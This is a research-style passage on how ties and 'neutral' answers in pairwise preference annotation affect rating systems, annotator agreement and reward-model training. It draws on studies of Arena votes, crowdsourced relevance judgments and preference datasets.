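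Agreement between annotators is also a poor guide to whether any one of them saw reasons on both sides. If three annotators picture an ordinary hug and two picture a hug from behind, they disagree, but none of them has seen reasons on both sides. Nighojkar and colleagues looked for other differences and found that conflicting items tended to be slightly longer (118 characters against 110 in one set), but they call these differences marginal and inconclusive. Asking annotators for their reasons would test the distinction directly.

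Missing context can produce ties too. Mushkani (2026), in *Pluralistic-Alignment Urbanism*, describes LIVS, a project in which Montréal residents compared computer-generated images of public spaces on criteria such as safety, comfort and accessibility. The researchers used earlier comparisons to tune an image model with direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. At a workshop, 25 residents then compared images from the tuned model with images from the original one:

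| Answer | Comparisons | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned model preferred | 700 | 33.3% |
| Original model preferred | 300 | 14.3% |
| Neutral | 1,100 | 52.4% |

A developer who drops the neutral answers can report that residents preferred the tuned model 70% of the time. Counting each neutral answer as half a vote for each model lowers the figure to 59.5%. Residents saw no winner in most comparisons, but readers can't tell that from either figure alone.

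The form offered a single neutral button for both indifference and indeterminacy. According to Mushkani, residents used it more often when the images looked similar, when the prompt was vague, or when a criterion required context that the images didn't show. The main text gives no numbers for this pattern. Similar images suggest that tuning changed little for that prompt, which is useful to know about the model. A vague prompt needs rewriting. If residents can't judge from a picture whether a square feels safe at night, changing the prompt or the model won't help.

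A tie can also reflect conflicting values. Mushkani notes that prompts about safety sometimes led the model to add police or security guards to a scene. Guards may reassure some residents and make others feel threatened, and one resident could feel both. Fatigue is another possible cause, which Mushkani acknowledges. To reduce fatigue, the platform limited each pair to three criteria. It also logged response times, which could help identify hurried answers.

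### When an improvement doesn't break the tie

Philosophers have a standard test for whether two things are really equal, known as the small-improvement argument. Take the two wedding toasts from the table. An annotator prefers neither. A writer then sharpens one joke in the funny toast, and the annotator prefers the new version to the old one but still doesn't prefer it to the moving toast. The argument runs:

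1. Neither the funny toast nor the moving toast is better than the other.
2. The improved funny toast is better than the original funny toast.
3. The improved funny toast is not better than the moving toast.
4. If two things are equally good, anything better than one of them is better than the other.

So the original toasts are not equally good. Together with the first premise, this means that none of the three usual relations (better, worse and equally good) holds between them.

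A threshold can produce the same answers, though, because ties under a threshold aren't transitive. The moving toast may be slightly better than the original funny toast and slightly worse than the improved one. Each difference can be too small for the annotator to report, even though the two combined are large enough to notice. The original toasts are then unequal, but only because the moving one is better. The first premise is therefore false, and the annotator's tie was no evidence for it.

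One reply to this objection is that, under a fixed threshold, repeated improvements soon break the tie. Suppose the writer revises the funny toast twice, and the annotator prefers each revision to the version before it. Each improvement must exceed the threshold, so the second revision is better than the original by more than two thresholds. If the original ties with the moving toast, it is worse by less than one threshold, if at all, so the second revision must beat the moving toast. If the annotator still calls that pair a tie, neither a fixed threshold nor one of Luce's semiorders can explain the answers.

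Letting the threshold vary repairs the objection. An annotator can easily spot an improved joke when comparing a toast with an edited copy, because everything else is the same. Comparing a funny toast with a moving one is harder, so the threshold may be much wider. The answers alone can't rule this out. More time or information might help, since either should narrow a threshold that comes from poor perception. If the annotator has studied both toasts for an hour, can describe every difference and still doesn't prefer the twice-improved toast, poor perception becomes an unlikely explanation.

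Philosophers also apply the argument to which option is better, not only to what people notice. Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, compares, for example, a career in accounting with one in skydiving. Someone could know everything relevant about both careers, find neither better, and still find neither better if the accounting salary were slightly higher. Chang concludes that such options can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good.

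This conclusion needs a further argument, because two options that stand in none of the usual relations might be incomparable. A terrible moving toast, for instance, is clearly worse than the funny one, so the two are comparable. The terrible toast could be improved in tiny steps until it becomes the moving toast in the example. If no tiny step can turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, the final pair must be comparable too. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that this argument exploits the vagueness of "comparable". It resembles the old paradox in which removing one grain never turns a heap into something else, yet removing enough grains leaves no heap. Another objection is that it is indeterminate whether the improved option is better, so the third premise is too strong. Chang replies that the hardest cases are not borderline cases of a vague word.

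A half-vote misrepresents both parity and incomparability, so developers don't need to decide between them. A Bradley-Terry model trained on the annotator's answers about the three toasts would score one toast higher than the other in both pairs that the annotator called ties, as in the earlier example with replies A, B and C.

### Paying to avoid a choice

Economists have tried to separate indifference from indecision by testing whether people will pay to avoid choosing. Someone who is indifferent between two options loses nothing by taking either one, so they shouldn't pay. Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006), in *Are preferences complete?*, let people postpone a choice between lotteries at a small cost, and concluded that people's preferences were significantly incomplete, meaning that for some pairs people neither preferred one option nor were indifferent. However, a person might also sensibly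 pay to wait because they expect to know their own taste better later, even if they have a mild preference now.

Cettolin and Riedl, in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, also report evidence of incomplete preferences, in this case for bets with unknown odds. Participants could choose one of two options or leave the decision to a fair coin, and the researchers took repeated use of the coin as a sign of indecision. The reasoning resembles the small-improvement argument. Someone who is indifferent between a bet and €5 should take €6 over the same bet, so a person who uses the coin for both amounts isn't simply indifferent. About half the participants appeared to have incomplete preferences.

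*Indifference or indecisiveness* (Qiu and Ong, 2017) used the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers to split €20 and a receiver accepts or rejects the offer. If the receiver rejects it, both get nothing. When an offer is unfair, the receiver's wish for money conflicts with their wish for fair treatment. Receivers first answered yes or no to each possible offer. They could then choose a probability of accepting each offer, in steps of 10%. For one offer picked at random, they stated how much they would pay, up to €2, to have that probability used instead of their yes-or-no answer, which cost nothing to use.

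Expected utility theory predicts that nobody will pay for a mixture of accepting and rejecting an offer. If accepting is better than rejecting, it is also better than any mixture of the two, and if they are equally good, a mixture is no better than either. Qiu and Ong show that several rival theories make the same prediction. Yet more than 90% of participants chose a mixture for at least one offer, and those participants chose one for 53% of offers on average. They were willing to pay for mixtures, and they offered more for probabilities near 50% than for probabilities near 0% or 100%. They also took longer to choose mixtures than to give certain answers, although someone who is indifferent has no reason to deliberate.

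The payments rule out simple indifference, but not every kind of settled preference. A receiver might prefer the mixture, rather than be undecided, because they think a 50% chance of losing the money is the right punishment for a mean offer. The game also builds in a conflict between motives, so the 53% figure doesn't estimate how often annotators are undecided.

A similar test for annotation could let people pass a pair to a colleague in exchange for a small cut in pay. An annotator who thinks both replies are equally good gains nothing from passing the pair on, but one who is undecided or has no opinion might. The incentives would be weaker than in the experiments, where people received what they chose, because annotators don't have to use the reply they pick. Response times are easier to collect, but a long pause before a tie can also mean that the annotator was searching for a small difference.

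### What ties on Arena depend on

Visitors to Arena decide for themselves what counts as a tie, so analysts can only infer their reasons for choosing one from the votes. Two analyses appear to reach opposite conclusions about whether ties show that two chatbots are close in quality.

In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1 rate the difficulty and subjectivity of 3,000 queries from 0 to 5. Draws were 1.37 times as likely for queries rated 0 for difficulty and 1.35 times as likely for those rated 0 for subjectivity. Across 106,000 votes, the chance of a draw stayed about the same as the gap between the two chatbots' ratings grew, until the widest tenth of gaps, where the risk ratio fell to between 0.89 and 0.96. Lee, by contrast, found a correlation of −0.575 between how often two chatbots tie and how far apart they are.

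| | Tang and colleagues | Lee |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | One vote | One pair of chatbots |
| Data for closeness | 106,000 votes on 55 chatbots | Pairs with at least 200 votes for a winner (34 in the main analysis) |
| Measure of closeness | Gap between ratings | Share of wins when ties are left out |
| Share of ties | 30% to 40% in each dataset | Median of 11.4% per pair |

Averaging explains part of the disagreement. Whether one vote is a tie depends on the question, the two replies and the visitor, so chatbot quality can predict only a little of the outcome. A pair's tie rate averages over hundreds of visitors and questions, which makes the chatbots' influence easier to see. But Lee's effect isn't small, since pairs in which the stronger chatbot wins at most 60% of decided votes have a median tie rate of 21.1%, almost double the overall median.

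The range of quality among the chatbots probably matters more. If equal chatbots tie 35% of the time, a Rao-Kupper model predicts a tie rate of 33% for a gap of 100 points on Arena's Elo scale and 26% for a gap of 200. So if most gaps in Tang and colleagues' data are below 100 points, even a model in which ties depend only on closeness in quality predicts their nearly flat result. Lee's pairs are further apart, and in the median pair the stronger chatbot wins 82% of decided votes. If equal chatbots tie 21% of the time, the same model predicts a tie rate of 14% for such a pair, not far from the observed 11.4%.

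The two analyses may also count different votes. Tang and colleagues don't say whether their draws include "both bad". Lee's tie rate is far below the 29.4% that *TODO* reports for a set of Arena conversations, which suggests that Lee counts only plain ties. "Both bad" votes could easily weaken the link with closeness, since a strong chatbot and a weak one can both fail on a hard question.

Both findings can therefore be true. Lee's evidence that close chatbots tie more often is reasonably good, although with 34 pairs the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about −0.29 to −0.77. Tang and colleagues' evidence that the query matters is plausible but rests on one AI judge's ratings. Their finding is also consistent with the idea that ties mark close replies. Two chatbots of very different quality can both name the capital of Australia correctly, and a visitor who calls their answers a tie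 is right about the replies, but that vote isn't evidence that the chatbots are equally good.

Rating systems make this mistake when they move two chatbots' ratings closer together after each draw. Tang and colleagues tested four systems on three sets of Arena votes, predicting each vote from the ratings before it. Skipping the updates after draws improved accuracy by a relative 0.5% to 3% on average, depending on the system, even though the systems still had to predict draws. The gains are small in absolute terms. On one dataset, Elo's accuracy rose from 43.9% to 45.0%. Skipping the same number of updates at random didn't help.

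Draws may still be informative, because the gain from ignoring them could come from how a rating system uses them. Elo, which counts a draw as half a win, gained the most from ignoring draws. TrueSkill, which models a draw as a performance difference within a margin, gained the least.

Lee compared three ways of counting ties, using the margin by which the stronger chatbot's share of votes exceeds 50%. The figures are for the 10th percentile, a pair closer than 90% of the others:

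| Treatment of ties | Margin | Judgments needed, according to Lee |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 13.3 points | 186 |
| Half-vote for each chatbot | 10.5 points | 300 |
| Counted against the first-listed chatbot | 9.3 points | 385 |

These numbers need some care because Lee's main analysis, which also drops ties, reports a margin of 8.2 points at the same percentile, so the pairs may not be the same. Lee's formula for a 90% chance of detecting a difference gives 149, 239 and 304 judgments for these margins, which are lower but in nearly the same proportions.

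Counting ties as half-votes takes no more judgments than dropping them when the goal is to detect which of two chatbots is better. If 21% of votes are ties, half-votes shrink a margin of 13.3 points to 10.5, as in the table. Lee's formula overstates how many judgments are needed to detect this smaller margin, because it assumes that every vote counts as 0 or 1, and a vote of 0.5 varies less. With the correct variance, half-votes require about 235 judgments in total. Dropping ties requires the same number, because about 235 votes are needed to collect 186 for a winner.

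## Whether a tie option makes annotators agree more

In *Transitivity, Time Consumption, and Quality of Preference Judgments in Crowdsourcing*, Hui and Berberich (2017) had crowd workers compare web pages, once with a tie option and once without. Agreement, measured by kappa, was about half as high with the option. It should have risen if annotators who would otherwise guess on the same close pair had both answered "tie".

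### Web pages with and without "equivalent"

The pages came from the TREC Web Track, a research program whose trained assessors had already graded how relevant each page was to a search query. Hui and Berberich chose 12 queries and 12 pages for each, four from each of three grades, which gave 66 pairs per query and 792 in total. Workers saw a query and two pages and answered "Which document is more relevant to the query?" They had to pick a page in one version of the task, but could also answer that the two were equivalent in the other. At least three workers judged each pair.

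| | Forced choice | With "equivalent" |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 51% A, 49% B | 30% A, 31% B, 39% equivalent |
| Kappa | 0.498 | 0.253 |
| Seconds to answer, after reading | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| Seconds in total | 34.2 | 32.4 |

Kappa here is Fleiss' kappa, which allows for more than two annotators. Given how often workers used each answer, these values mean that two workers agreed on about 75% of pairs under forced choice and 51% with the third answer. The difference in kappa is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.005), but the differences in time could be.

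Hui and Berberich then took the majority label for each pair and checked every set of three pages for transitivity. The last column shows the expected result for random labels with the same tie rate.

| Labels on the three pairs | Transitive | Random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | 96% | 75% |
| Tie option, all sets | 75% | 45% |
| Tie option, no ties in the set | 98% | 75% |
| Tie option, one tie | 90% | 50% |
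| Tie option, two or three ties | 32% | 18% |

When a page tied with two others, those two usually didn't tie with each other. This can happen even if annotators make no mistakes, because ties defined by a threshold aren't transitive. Search researchers save money by inferring some comparisons from others, but they can't safely do this with ties.

### Joining the answers

To find the source of the disagreement, Hui and Berberich merged two of the answers in the three-answer data and recomputed kappa.

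| Answers joined | Kappa |
|---|---|
| None | 0.253 |
| "Equivalent" and "A is better" | 0.247 |
| "Equivalent" and "B is better" | 0.266 |
| "A is better" and "B is better" | 0.073 |

When the two winner labels are merged, so that each judgment is either "winner" or "tie", workers agreed on about 56% of pairs, compared with 52% expected by chance. Hui and Berberich conclude that the threshold for naming a winner is unclear and varies between judges. A tie option adds a decision, because each judge must first settle whether the difference is large enough to count.

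(The four values don't fit together exactly. Fleiss' kappa for three answers is a weighted average of the three two-answer kappas, which comes to about 0.19 here instead of 0.253. Averaging over queries may explain some of the gap.)

Agreement on ties will be lower than agreement on winners even if all annotators have the same threshold, because "tie" lies between the two winners and noise can carry a judgment across either edge of the band. The low value in the last row therefore doesn't prove that thresholds vary. The next table shows how much lower agreement on ties is in a threshold model with normally distributed noise and score differences, set to produce 39% ties. The first two model rows use the noise level that would give a kappa of 0.50 under forced choice.

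| | Three answers | "Tie" joined to one winner | Winners joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | 0.25 | 0.25 and 0.27 | 0.07 |
| Same threshold for everyone | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.20 |
| Half the workers never tie, half tie on 78% of pairs | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.06 |
| Same threshold, noisier workers | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.05 |

If all workers share one threshold, the model produces the right pattern, but its values are too high. Giving workers very different thresholds brings the model close to the data, which supports Hui and Berberich's conclusion. Assuming noisier workers instead works about equally well. But those workers would have reached a kappa of only 0.27 under forced choice, so this explanation requires the workers in the tie version to have been worse judges. They may have been, since they had less practice. The reported averages imply about 146 workers with 20 judgments each in the tie version,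 compared with about 50 workers with 55 judgments each in the forced-choice version.

The tie rates of individual annotators are better evidence that thresholds vary. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) collected expert judgments of aesthetic quality, and its annotators' tie rates ranged from 0% to 25.7%. Annotators with higher tie rates also agreed less with the group's consensus. The paper suggests that excessive ties hide real differences in quality, but some of the lower agreement may be arithmetic, because an annotator who often answers "tie" picks fewer winners from which to build a ranking.

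### Objections to the comparison

Three answers leave more room for disagreement than two, which Hui and Berberich mention as a possible reason for the lower kappa. Their own test counts against this explanation, because kappa stays near 0.25 when they merge "equivalent" with one of the winners, leaving two answers. The merged data aren't quite the same as forced choices, though, since every tie goes to the same side, whereas people who had to choose would presumably have split.

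A more serious objection is that crowd workers aren't trained judges. Hui and Berberich cite an earlier study by Kazai and colleagues in which crowd workers and trained judges both had a tie option. The crowd workers reached a kappa of 0.24, almost the same as in Hui and Berberich's experiment, but the trained judges reached 0.54. In another study they cite, by Carterette and colleagues, six trained judges without a tie option agreed on 74.5% of pairs, a kappa of about 0.49. Trained judges therefore seem to agree about equally well with and without the option. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different pages and people, but it suggests that a tie option reduces agreement most when annotators haven't learned what a tie means.

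Workers can agree with each other and still be wrong, so Hui and Berberich compared the majority labels with the assessors' grades. A pair counts as an expert tie if both pages have the same grade, which is true of 216 of the 792 pairs.

| | Forced choice | With "equivalent" |
|---|---|---|
| Different grades: workers pick the better page | 81% | 62% |
| Different grades: workers pick the worse page | 19% | 7% |
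| Different grades: workers answer "equivalent" | n/a | 31% |
| Same grade: workers answer "equivalent" | n/a | 60% |

The third premise of the argument for a tie option is that annotators use it on pairs without a meaningful difference and only on those. Here the majority label was "equivalent" for 60% of the pairs that experts had graded equally. Because the experts had graded most pairs differently, those pairs received 58% of all "equivalent" labels. Some expert grades may be wrong (Hui and Berberich found about 20 pages that seemed to be misgraded), but that is too few to explain so many "equivalent" labels.

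Forced choice matches the experts better than a tie option only under an assumption about how the experts would have broken their ties. On the raw labels, kappa is 0.419 with a tie option and 0.358 with forced choice, but a forced choice can never match an expert tie. Hui and Berberich therefore assumed that, if forced to choose, the experts would have picked the same page as the workers on half of their ties. This raises kappa for forced choice to 0.530, significantly above 0.419, and they conclude that a tie option clearly lowers the quality of crowdsourced labels.

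That conclusion is too strong. The assumption gives forced choice credit for half of the expert ties but leaves the tie version's score unchanged. The published percentages and kappas are also consistent only if the remaining expert ties stayed in the data as ties, which lowers chance agreement from 50% to about 43%. If the experts had picked the other page in those cases, kappa would be about 0.47. Tossing a coin for every tie, whether it came from an expert or from the workers, treats the two versions more evenly. Forced choice then matches the experts on 73% of pairs, and the tie version matches them on 70%. The tie option made workers agree much less with each other but reduced accuracy only slightly.

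### Experiments in which a third answer helped

*Relaxed forced choice improves performance of visual quality assessment methods* (Jenadeleh, Zagermann and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which the same 254 crowd workers used both formats. They saw two pictures of black dots at a time and were asked which had more. One picture always had 300 dots and the other had between 302 and 340. Each worker answered 40 questions with two possible answers and 40 with "not sure" as a third, and the order of the two formats was random.

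Workers rated the version with "not sure" as slightly less mentally demanding (a median of 75 out of 100, against 77.5), although the overall workload score was 57.5 for both. Jenadeleh and colleagues counted each "not sure" as half right and half wrong. They report that the results then fit their statistical model better and followed the real numbers of dots more closely. The raw counts from the 235 workers who passed the quality checks are less favorable:

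| | Correct | Wrong | "Not sure" | Correct, with half-votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | 71.7% | 28.3% | n/a | 71.7% |
| With "not sure" | 65.3% | 24.7% | 10.0% | 70.3% |

With the third answer available, workers gave 603 fewer correct answers and 328 fewer wrong ones than under forced choice. If they would otherwise have answered as they did under forced choice, they would have been right about 65% of the time when they said they weren't sure. The margin of error is more than ten points either way, but the figure is close to the 67% that Peirce and Jastrow found with weights. Half-votes also made workers look less sensitive than they were, raising the estimated difference they could detect 75% of the time from 25.2 dots to 27.1. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk found the same kind of bias in their simulations.

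These results are also evidence against the third premise. When the pictures had 300 and 302 dots, workers who had to choose were right only 55% of the time, yet when "not sure" was an option, it made up only 14% of answers. With 300 and 340 dots, it made up 6%. The share of "not sure" answers differed far less between the easiest and hardest pairs than accuracy did.

All of this concerns accuracy, not agreement between people. An older hearing-aid study that people often cite in favor of a third answer doesn't measure agreement between people either. In *Paired-Comparison Hearing Aid Preferences* (Punch, Rakerd and Amlani, 2001), 15 listeners compared nine sound settings while speech played against background noise. According to Jenadeleh and colleagues, listeners' answers were more reliable on a retest when they had a "not sure" option. But listeners can each use their own threshold for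 "not sure" consistently and still disagree with each other about where it should be.

Jepsen and Jensen (2026), in *Perceptual Differences and Preferences in Speech Enhancement*, argue that a "no preference" answer is useful because it separates equivalent recordings from real disagreement. This can be checked because they also tested whether listeners could hear a difference. The 92 listeners compared speech recordings that different programs had cleaned of noise. In one part, they heard three clips, two of them identical, and picked the odd one out correctly 70% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. In the other part, they stated a preference in 68% of trials.

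Jepsen and Jensen note that these two figures are close, but the 70% includes lucky guesses. If listeners either heard the difference or guessed blindly, they heard it in only about 55% of trials, so some probably stated preferences between clips they couldn't tell apart. The evidence is only suggestive, since finding the odd clip among three may be harder than noticing a difference between two. If the gap is real, "no preference" misses some of the equivalent recordings it is meant to identify.

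### Agreement about the outputs of language models

The best-known agreement figures for chatbots come from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), in which 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared six models' answers to MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions. With ties included, two people agreed 63% of the time on the first part and 67% on the second, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three options. With ties left out, they agreed 81% and 82% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

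All the annotators had a tie option, and the analysts calculated the higher figures after removing the ties, so these figures don't measure agreement under forced choice. Removing ties also removes many of the hardest comparisons, since Lee found that ties are most common between closely matched chatbots. Under forced choice, the annotators who answered "tie" would have had to pick a winner on those pairs, and their picks would probably have agreed less often.

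On the first part, the paper reports 721 votes with ties and 479 without. If each vote is a pair of people judging the same answers, the two named opposite winners in about 91 cases, and in about 176 one named a winner while the other answered "tie". About two thirds of the disagreements were therefore over whether there was a winner. The proportion is nearly the same on the second part.

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, report enough detail for the same calculation. They took 720 pairs of replies from HH-RLHF, the dataset that the running and suit examples come from, and had 33 graduate students judge them again, with two students judging each pair. This time the students could answer that they preferred neither reply, and they did so 20% of the time. The two students gave the same answer on 59% of pairs and named opposite winners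 on 19%. On the remaining 22%, only one of them named a winner.

| | Agreement when both name a winner | The same, as kappa | Kappa for whether there is a winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, first part | 81% | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| MT-Bench, second part | 82% | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Dsouza and Kovatchev | 72% | 0.45 | 0.31 |

In each case, people agreed less on whether to call a tie than on which reply was better. Their agreement was still much higher than the 0.073 among crowd workers who compared web pages. Both groups were mostly graduate students, and Dsouza and Kovatchev's group had an hour of training, which fits the earlier contrast between trained judges and crowd workers.

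Agreement on ties can be high when it is clear what counts as a tie. In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026), three annotators compared 100 pairs of solution paths, with the option to call both equally good or equally bad. They called between 41% and 53% of the pairs ties, yet kappa was 0.71, and all three gave the same answer on 70 pairs. The paper describes the task as objectively decidable. A person who decides that both paths are wrong has a reason that others can check, unlike someone who finds two wedding toasts about equally good.

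Agreement between people and AI judges also falls when ties are counted. *ReFigBench* (2026), a test in which AI models rebuild scientific figures as editable slides, compared an AI judge's scores with human choices. The two agreed on 72.4% of the comparisons in which the person named a winner (a kappa of about 0.45). With human ties included, kappa was between 0.25 and 0.28, whether the judge's scores were treated as tied when they were equal, within two points or within five. A badly chosen cut-off therefore doesn't explain the drop. AI judges that choose between replies directly may rarely call ties. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), GPT-4.1 called ties in only 4.25% of single-turn Arena conversations and missed many of the ties that people had called.

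### When a tie counts as agreement

Some studies report much higher agreement with ties because of how they count ties. Alongside strict agreement, Dsouza and Kovatchev report "soft" agreement, which counts two annotators as disagreeing only if they pick opposite winners. Agreement is 59% under the strict rule and 81% under the soft one. *Single- vs. Dual-Prompt Dialogue Generation with LLMs for Job Interviews* (2025) applies the same soft rule to two AI judges, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. In one comparison, it raises their agreement from 30.5% to 86.5%, and the paper describes agreement under this rule as high.

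Counting a tie as agreement with any answer is useful for finding outright contradictions, but it can't show that a tie option improves agreement. An annotator who answers "tie" to everything would agree perfectly with everyone. Adding the option will almost always raise agreement measured this way, because every tie removes a possible contradiction.

### Asking for a preference after the scores

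Meta took the opposite approach in the evaluation of SAM Audio, a model that extracts one sound, such as a barking dog, from a recording. Annotators scored two extracted clips from 1 to 5, so the clips could tie, and then said which they preferred. *SAM Audio* (Shi, Tjandra et al., 2025) reports that asking for both scores and a preference made annotators agree more than asking for either alone. It measures agreement with Gwet's AC2, another statistic that corrects for chance, but gives no agreement figures. The average gap between the two scores also grew by about 0.15 points, perhaps because annotators who knew they would have to compare the clips looked harder for a difference.

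Shi and colleagues' report fits the pattern in the other studies, but it is weak evidence against tie options. They call the question a forced choice, but the annotator instructions allow the answer "Can't decide". They also describe the question as always present, but under the instructions it appears only when the two scores are equal, so it is unclear which version produced the improvement. Annotators took about two minutes per pair to answer all the questions, compared with one minute to give only a preference.

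### Whether the same pairs stay ambiguous

A tie option makes most sense if ambiguity is a property of the pair, so that a close pair looks close to every annotator and in any annotation format. Dsouza and Kovatchev tested this by having the same students judge the same replies twice, once by comparing the two replies in a pair and once by rating each reply separately from 1 to 5. Agreement was similar in both formats, with a kappa of 0.40 for the comparisons and 0.38 for preferences inferred from the ratings.

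The two formats produced disagreement on mostly different pairs, though. Dsouza and Kovatchev called an item ambiguous if the two students' answers were at least three points apart. Only about a quarter of the items that were ambiguous in one format were also ambiguous in the other, compared with the 11% to 15% expected by chance. They conclude that very few items are ambiguous under every design, and that the difficulty depends more on the task than on the replies.

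This finding applies only to strong disagreements. Students rated each pair from −2 (first reply much better) to 2 (second reply much better), with 0 for no preference. A pair counted as ambiguous if two students chose opposite winners and at least one of them thought the difference was large. With a tie option, 13% of the pairs were ambiguous. A pair that either student called a tie can't be ambiguous, so the study doesn't show whether the same pairs get ties on every form.

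## Why ties do not record disagreement between annotators

In Dsouza and Kovatchev's experiment, the two students chose opposite winners on about a fifth of pairs, even though they had a tie option. This counts against the fifth premise of the argument for a tie option, which says that label ambiguity comes from pairs with no difference that justifies a preference.

An annotator who answers "tie" reports only their own view of the two replies, while disagreement is a difference between the views of at least two people. If annotators are divided but each has a clear preference, none of them has a reason to answer "tie", so the labels may contain no ties.

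### Two pairs with the same average

Suppose four annotators compare two pairs of replies. In the first pair, both replies name Canberra as the capital of Australia in almost the same words. In the second, both replies answer a question about whether to give a gold or a silver necklace, but reply A is long and reply B is short. Two annotators like detail and strongly prefer A. The other two want a quick answer and strongly prefer B.

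| | Canberra pair | Necklace pair |
|---|---|---|
| Labels from −2 (B much better) to 2 (A much better) | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 2, 2, −2, −2 |
| Average if a win is 1 and a tie is 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ties | 4 | 0 |
| Label if only one person annotates | Tie | A much better, or B much better |

A pair that all four annotators mark as a tie also has the same effect on a Bradley-Terry reward model as a pair that splits them two to two. If a tie counts as half a vote for each reply, both pairs give the same average loss, so the model learns to score the two replies equally. It does so even though the choice of reply matters to every annotator in the split pair and to none in the tied pair.

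A developer who has all four labels can easily tell the pairs apart. With only one annotator per pair, the necklace pair always gets a confident label, but which side it favors depends on who labeled it. A thousand such pairs would produce about 500 strong preferences for each side and no ties.

If a population is evenly divided, a second annotator reveals the division only half the time, because two random members agree on 50% of pairs. Three agree on 25%, and four agree on 12.5%. If the population is divided 70 to 30, four agree on about 25%.

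### Asking what most people prefer

A defender of the tie option could instead ask annotators to predict which reply most people would prefer, and to answer "tie" when they expect an even split. Liu, Pan and colleagues proposed wording of this kind, in which "same" stands for 50% of the population. If all four annotators know that people are divided about long answers, the necklace pair then gets four ties.

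But the Canberra pair gets four ties too, so the new question removes the difference that the ordinary answers showed between the two pairs. It also hides uneven splits. If 60% of people prefer A, an annotator who predicts the majority correctly will answer "A", and the data will not record the other 40%.

The answer also depends on who "most people" are. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compared crowd workers with screened experts in MultiPref, a dataset in which two annotators from each group judged each of 10,461 pairs. On 2,885 pairs, the two crowd workers agreed with each other and so did the two experts, but the groups gave different labels on 23.6% of these pairs and named opposite winners on 9.2% (about 265 pairs). In the pairs with opposite winners, each response got two votes and no annotator chose a tie, as in the necklace example, although every annotator had that option.

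The total number of two-two splits is probably higher than 265, because Jha's count leaves out pairs on which each group had one vote for A and one for B. Two votes for A can fall among four annotators in six ways, and both come from the same group in only two of those. If group membership made no difference, the 265 pairs would be about a third of all two-two splits, which would total about 800, or 7.6% of the dataset.

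Jha's figures show that the majority a person is asked to predict may differ depending on which team labels the pair. They don't show that experts and crowd workers have different tastes, because the two experts on a pair disagreed with each other half the time, and some reversals would occur between any two teams of two.

Splits like these can cancel out when developers rank models. Jha ranked the six models in MultiPref separately with each group's labels and got the same order, although resampling the pairs changed the position of at least one model 28% of the time. The splits do not cancel out in the same way during training, because a reward model learns from the label on each pair.

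### How often preferences diverge

Zhang and colleagues give the fullest account of pairs on which annotators choose opposite winners, which they call diverging preferences. They obtained the individual annotators' labels for MultiPref and HelpSteer2, whose creators had previously published only aggregated labels.

MultiPref annotators could call two replies tied or say that one was slightly or significantly better. HelpSteer2 annotators scored each reply separately, so Zhang and colleagues treated a difference of one point as a slight preference and two or more as a significant one. They counted a pair as diverging if annotators disagreed about which reply was better, but left out pairs on which everyone answered "tie" or had only a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of pairs diverged in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. On 11% of pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2, some annotators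 significantly preferred one reply and others significantly preferred the other.

The tie option in MultiPref therefore didn't prevent frequent splits. But the rates alone don't refute the fifth premise, because noise can split annotators too. Suppose all replies are equally good and every answer is random, with a 30% chance of a tie, a 25% chance of a slight preference for each reply and a 10% chance of a significant preference for each. Four annotators would then produce a diverging pair 42% of the time, and significant preferences in both directions 10% of the time. Those rates are close to MultiPref's 39% and 11%. Random answers can't explain all the splits, since they would give a kappa of zero and MultiPref's is 0.268, but they could explain many of them.

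Annotators sometimes disagree more often about whether a pair is a tie than about which answer is better. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), six people each compared 120 pairs of answers, and the analysis excluded the person who agreed least with the others. When two of the remaining five gave a pair different labels, 63% of the time one had chosen "tie" and the other had named a winner. When both named a winner, they agreed well, with an average kappa of 0.68. A tie option can't capture the other 37% of disagreements, because the two people named opposite winners even though both could have chosen "tie".

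### Taste, unclear tasks and mistakes

To find out why preferences diverge, Zhang and colleagues read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and drew up ten categories of causes. Three of the researchers then classified 50 new pairs from each dataset. A pair can fall into several categories, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt has more than one sensible reading | 20% | 22% |
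| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal because the model can't do the task | 4% | 4% |
| One reply complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both replies refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a reply | 14% | 24% |

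In one example, a user asks for a refried beans recipe in the style of "Jabberwocky", and people disagree about which nonsense poem is better. In another, a user asks for an explanation of Schrödinger's cat, and the replies are written for readers with different amounts of physics knowledge. In a third, a user designing a video game about overthrowing the US government gets a refusal from one model and an enthusiastic reply from the other. The replies in each pair differ visibly and people want different things, so none of these pairs is close in the sense of the fifth premise.

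Zhang and colleagues conclude that more than 75% of disagreements involve causes like complexity, verbosity or an unclear prompt, and that most disagreements reflect individual preferences rather than annotators' mistakes. Even the error category concerns mistakes in the replies, which some annotators miss and others consider minor.

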